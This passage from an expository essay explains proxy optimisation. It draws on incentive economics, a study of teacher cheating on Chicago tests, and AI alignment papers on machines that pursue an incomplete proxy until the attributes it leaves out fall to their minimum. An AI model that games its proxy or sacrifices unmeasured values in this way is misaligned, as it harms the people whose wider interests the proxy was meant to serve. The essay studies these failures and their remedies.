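Their third theorem concerns an agent under a softer constraint, which keeps it close to a random choice among the best uninformed plans. They prove that however little information the designer can supply, some reward function and some amount of optimisation pressure will make the agent do better than the uninformed baseline. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, requires only that some of those uninformed plans might turn out better than others.

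Gentle pressure works because it makes the plans that the proxy favours slightly more likely. If the proxy is even slightly positively related to the designer's wishes among those plans, the average result improves, and the agent stays far from the strange outcomes where the proxy fails. Strong pressure can lead the agent to those outcomes, because it pushes the agent to wherever the proxy is highest. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that a designer's actual proxy will work. The improvement may also be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount of pressure.

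### The same gap with a different result

In the first bell-curve example, the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an average error of 2.7. Candidates who score above 3 in the heavy-tailed example have the same average error. A wider search would improve the goal in the first example, but a higher cutoff would soon make it worse in the second. A developer therefore cannot tell from the size of the error whether to continue.

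A growing gap doesn't settle the matter either, because the gap grows in both examples. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations suggest that with log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed, the goal can rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, though they could not prove it. These models also assume a fixed set of candidates, but people who know how they will be scored can change what they do.

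## Why stronger rewards move effort away from the goal

Around 1990, American supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected the policy to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking and clear writing, and thought a fixed salary would be better. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom built an economic model in which the opponents can be right.

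### A bonus for one task, paid for by the others

In the standard model of incentive pay, a worker has one task and a bigger bonus gets more of it done. The drawback is that results depend partly on luck, and a cautious worker wants extra pay to accept an uncertain income. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks that draw on the same time and attention. If only one task earns a bonus, the worker gives up bonus pay for every hour spent on the others.

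They also assumed that people do some work without any bonus. Suppose a salaried teacher is content to teach 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how the hours are divided, because all teaching is equally tiring. The head teacher can ask for 20 hours on tested skills and 20 on everything else. If the school then pays even a small bonus for test results, the teacher earns most by spending every hour on tested skills.

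Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof is about a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless to the owner without some of these qualities, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This may explain why such bonuses are rare in home renovation, where delays are frequent, but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

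The all-or-nothing result depends on the tasks being perfect substitutes for the worker. In a milder case, let an extra hour on tested skills be worth *p*, let an hour of other teaching be worth *q*, and suppose that each hour added to tested skills displaces *c* hours of the rest. For a test with no random error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per hour becomes

*p* − *cq*.

If tested and untested teaching are each worth $20 an hour, and each hour of tested teaching displaces half an hour of untested teaching, the best bonus is $10. If untested teaching is worth $40 an hour, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth more than $40, the formula gives a negative bonus, so the school would pay teachers more for lower scores. Teachers could collect that money by letting scores fall on purpose, so the school does best to pay no bonus. A more accurate test would not change this,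 because the example already assumes a perfectly accurate one.

The formula can also justify a bonus larger than *p*. If teaching grammar makes it easier to teach essay writing, *c* is negative and the school should pay more. Opponents of a bonus therefore need to show that the neglected work competes with the rewarded work.

An employer can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing up the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with a strong bonus, and the harder-to-measure tasks to another, on a salary. For example, one teacher could drill basic skills while another taught reasoning. The work can't be divided this way when both tasks are part of the same act, as when a nurse has to be both quick and gentle. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) propose another option in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*. They argue that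 when some of a company's goals are easier to measure than others, its investors may gain from appointing a manager who does not share their preferences.

Fast-food chains seem to behave as the model predicts. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, before costs, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees profit from the restaurant's long-term value, so they need a strong reward for current sales to balance it. A salaried manager with the same reward might neglect the long term. This is weak evidence for the model, because people who buy a franchise probably differ from people who apply for a manager's job.

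### When extra effort costs more than it gains

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) uses a model of this kind to compare performance measures by how much they distort effort and how much risk they put on the worker. Ignoring risk makes the distortion simple enough to derive in a few lines.

A worker divides effort between two tasks, written *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂). The goal gains *f*·*a*, which means *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the measure rises by *g*·*a*. Effort costs the worker ½|*a*|², or half of *a*₁² + *a*₂², so each extra unit is harder than the last. If the employer pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of the measure, the worker does best to choose *a* = *bg*. The net value, which is the gain in the goal minus the cost of the effort, is then

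*b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|².

Suppose both tasks matter equally, so *f* = (1, 1), but the measure counts only the first, so *g* = (1, 0).

| Bonus rate | Gain in the goal | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

The goal's gross gain rises all the way down the table, and the measure matches it exactly. The scheme still becomes wasteful, because the cost of effort grows faster than the gain. The employer has to cover that cost, since nobody will keep a job that doesn't compensate for the strain. At a rate of 2, the worker could have produced a gain of 2.8 for the goal at the same cost by splitting effort between the tasks.

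The best bonus rate is (*f*·*g*)/|*g*|², which is 1 here. It achieves cos²*θ* of the greatest possible net value, where *θ* is the angle between *f* and *g*. At 45 degrees, that share is half. At 90 degrees, the measure is useless and the best bonus is zero.

### Gaming that starts above a threshold

So far the worker has only done too much of something useful. Now suppose the worker can also game the measure, and that each unit of gaming raises the measure by 1 but lowers the goal by 2. Even a little gaming has a cost, such as the trouble of arranging it, the risk of getting caught or a bad conscience. If *x* units of gaming cost the worker *kx* + ½*x*², the worker games only when *b* is greater than *k*, and then chooses *x* = *b* − *k*. With *k* = 1, and the second task left out because nobody does it, the results are these:

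| Bonus rate | Useful effort | Gaming | Measure | Goal, before the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Up to a rate of 1, the measure and the goal are identical. An employer who tried the scheme at that rate would find no gaming, and might then double the bonus and lose the whole gain. A successful trial with a small reward is therefore poor evidence of how a large one will work.

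Past the threshold, the goal falls only because this gaming is so harmful. If each unit of gaming lowered the goal by 0.5 instead of 2, the goal would keep rising at half its earlier rate, though the gap between the measure and the goal would still widen.

The threshold works like the break-even price for farming rats, except that the bonus must also outweigh the worker's reluctance. Because the threshold differs from person to person, gaming should spread gradually through a large workforce as the bonus rises, starting with those who have most to gain or find it easiest. The same reasoning applies to false reporting.

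### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

In 1989 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had given her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. To find out how common such cheating was, Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* examined every answer that Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades gave on a yearly multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. The data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately.

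They looked for two signs that an adult had tampered with the answers. One was a large jump in a class's scores followed by little progress or a decline the next year, since pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. They ranked every class by its gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class near the top one year and near the bottom the next scores close to 2.

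The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked whether pupils' answers were unusually alike overall, whether they were much more alike on some questions than on others, and whether pupils got hard questions right but missed easy ones.

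Odd answers and odd jumps in scores can each occur without cheating. Across most classes the two were almost unrelated, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with odd jumps rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in ordinary classes to estimate how many of these extreme classes would have had odd jumps without cheating, and attributed the excess to cheating. This let them estimate how many classes cheated without judging each one individually.

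They estimated that cheating occurred in about 4% to 5% of classes each year. The figure is probably too low. When they tested the method by changing six answers on the sheets of half a class, it detected the cheating less than 60% of the time. When they simulated a good teacher who produced a similar improvement, it wrongly flagged the teacher only 2% of the time. The estimate also leaves out teachers who filled in questions that pupils had left blank, a milder practice that seemed quite common.

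In spring 2002 the Chicago school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the usual test, under conditions that prevented cheating. These are the average gains in reading since the previous year, in points on the test's standard scale:

| Classes | Gain on the usual test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
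| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Classes whose teachers were suspected of cheating lost more than half of their gain on the retest, while classes with apparently good teachers kept all of theirs. Jacob and Levitt had chosen the groups before the retest, so this is strong evidence that their method separates cheating from good teaching. The retest doesn't show whether the good teachers had neglected untested subjects, because it covered the same skills as the original test.

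Until 1996, parents and teachers had mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. A new policy that year put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If the school did not improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades also had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths to move up a grade.

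Cheating then increased in the weakest classes. In a class one standard deviation below average, one of the two changes raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, compared with an average rate of 1.1%. Classes with average or stronger pupils, which neither policy threatened much, showed no increase. We would expect this pattern if people cheat only when the reward exceeds their threshold.

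Other comparisons fit too. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades, where the teacher had to handle two different tests. These comparisons are less convincing on their own, because the classes being compared may differ in other ways.

Chicago's policy was a fairly strong threat, although the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during these years. Most classes still showed no sign of tampering. Jacob and Levitt cite several earlier studies suggesting that such policies can raise achievement, and others in which schools moved teaching away from untested subjects or put more pupils in special education. The results show that a rise in cheating can be concentrated among the people under most pressure, and so hardly appear in an average. They don't show whether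 Chicago's pupils learned more or less overall.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Baker's worker eventually stops because effort is tiring. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines a machine that pursues a proxy until it runs out of resources. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

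If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy measures, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. Limited attention and space mean that the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. With a minimum of zero and an invented starting point, the system might go through these stages:

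| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, rewarding the proxy shifts resources to attributes that were too low, and everyone gains. But it keeps taking resources from the two attributes the proxy leaves out, even after the losses outweigh the gains.

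Letting an attribute the proxy leaves out fall to its minimum isn't always a disaster, since that attribute may not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore worked out two conditions under which pursuing any incomplete proxy must eventually push total value below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to happen when each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there already is. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to reduce total value by that much.

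In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that these conditions don't identify the right cases. In Neth's example, total value is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy gives about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. Someone who starts with 3 of each therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 in total value, while someone who starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition on the shape of the problem holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the loss from the gain. It also excludes any situation with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm there too.

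Neth proposes a simpler condition. Pursuing the proxy will leave things worse than they are now if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. The recommendation system meets this condition because its best possible total with diversity at zero is 17.3, below its starting total of 18.8. This condition is more useful in practice because it requires judging only the present and one kind of future, rather than all possible worlds.

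A proxy that includes every attribute can still be dangerous if it weighs them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Both figures are accurate, but with a fixed budget the system can serve more meals by buying worse ingredients. The paper proves that a proxy can always favour more of both and still lead the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

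Their theorem proves that such a proxy exists, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to choose it. A wrong weight often does limited damage. Suppose the goal is to maximise the sum of two attributes whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible sum is 14.1. Maximising a proxy that gives one attribute three times the weight of the other still achieves 12.6, while maximising a proxy that leaves one out achieves 10.

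### Changing the proxy before it does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, the designer works out which attributes would add the most total value if given an extra unit of resources, and tells the machine to increase those. In the recommendation system, these are always the lowest attributes. The designer would begin with revenue and engagement, as before, but would stop the machine when all four attributes reached 5, because trading one for another would no longer add value.

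They proved that this leads to steady improvement if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer checks it, and if it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises its proxy score. Without the second assumption, a machine might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The designer must also remain able to change the proxy. Another remedy is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged. The two remedies can be combined by letting the machine trade only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable while the rest stay fixed. This eventually reaches the best possible state.

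Neth points out a serious problem with the full remedy. The designer would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and people usually use proxies because they can't do that. Neth's own proposal, "chill optimization", requires much less. The designer uses the best proxy available, checks only whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stops to look for a better proxy when they get worse. This won't find the best possible state, and the designer may stop too late if the harm is sudden or hard to reverse.

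Even that weaker remedy needs some evidence that is hard for the people or machines under pressure to influence. Chicago obtained such evidence about false scores by retesting about 100 classes. To find out whether teachers were also neglecting what the test left out, the city would have had to give pupils a different test.
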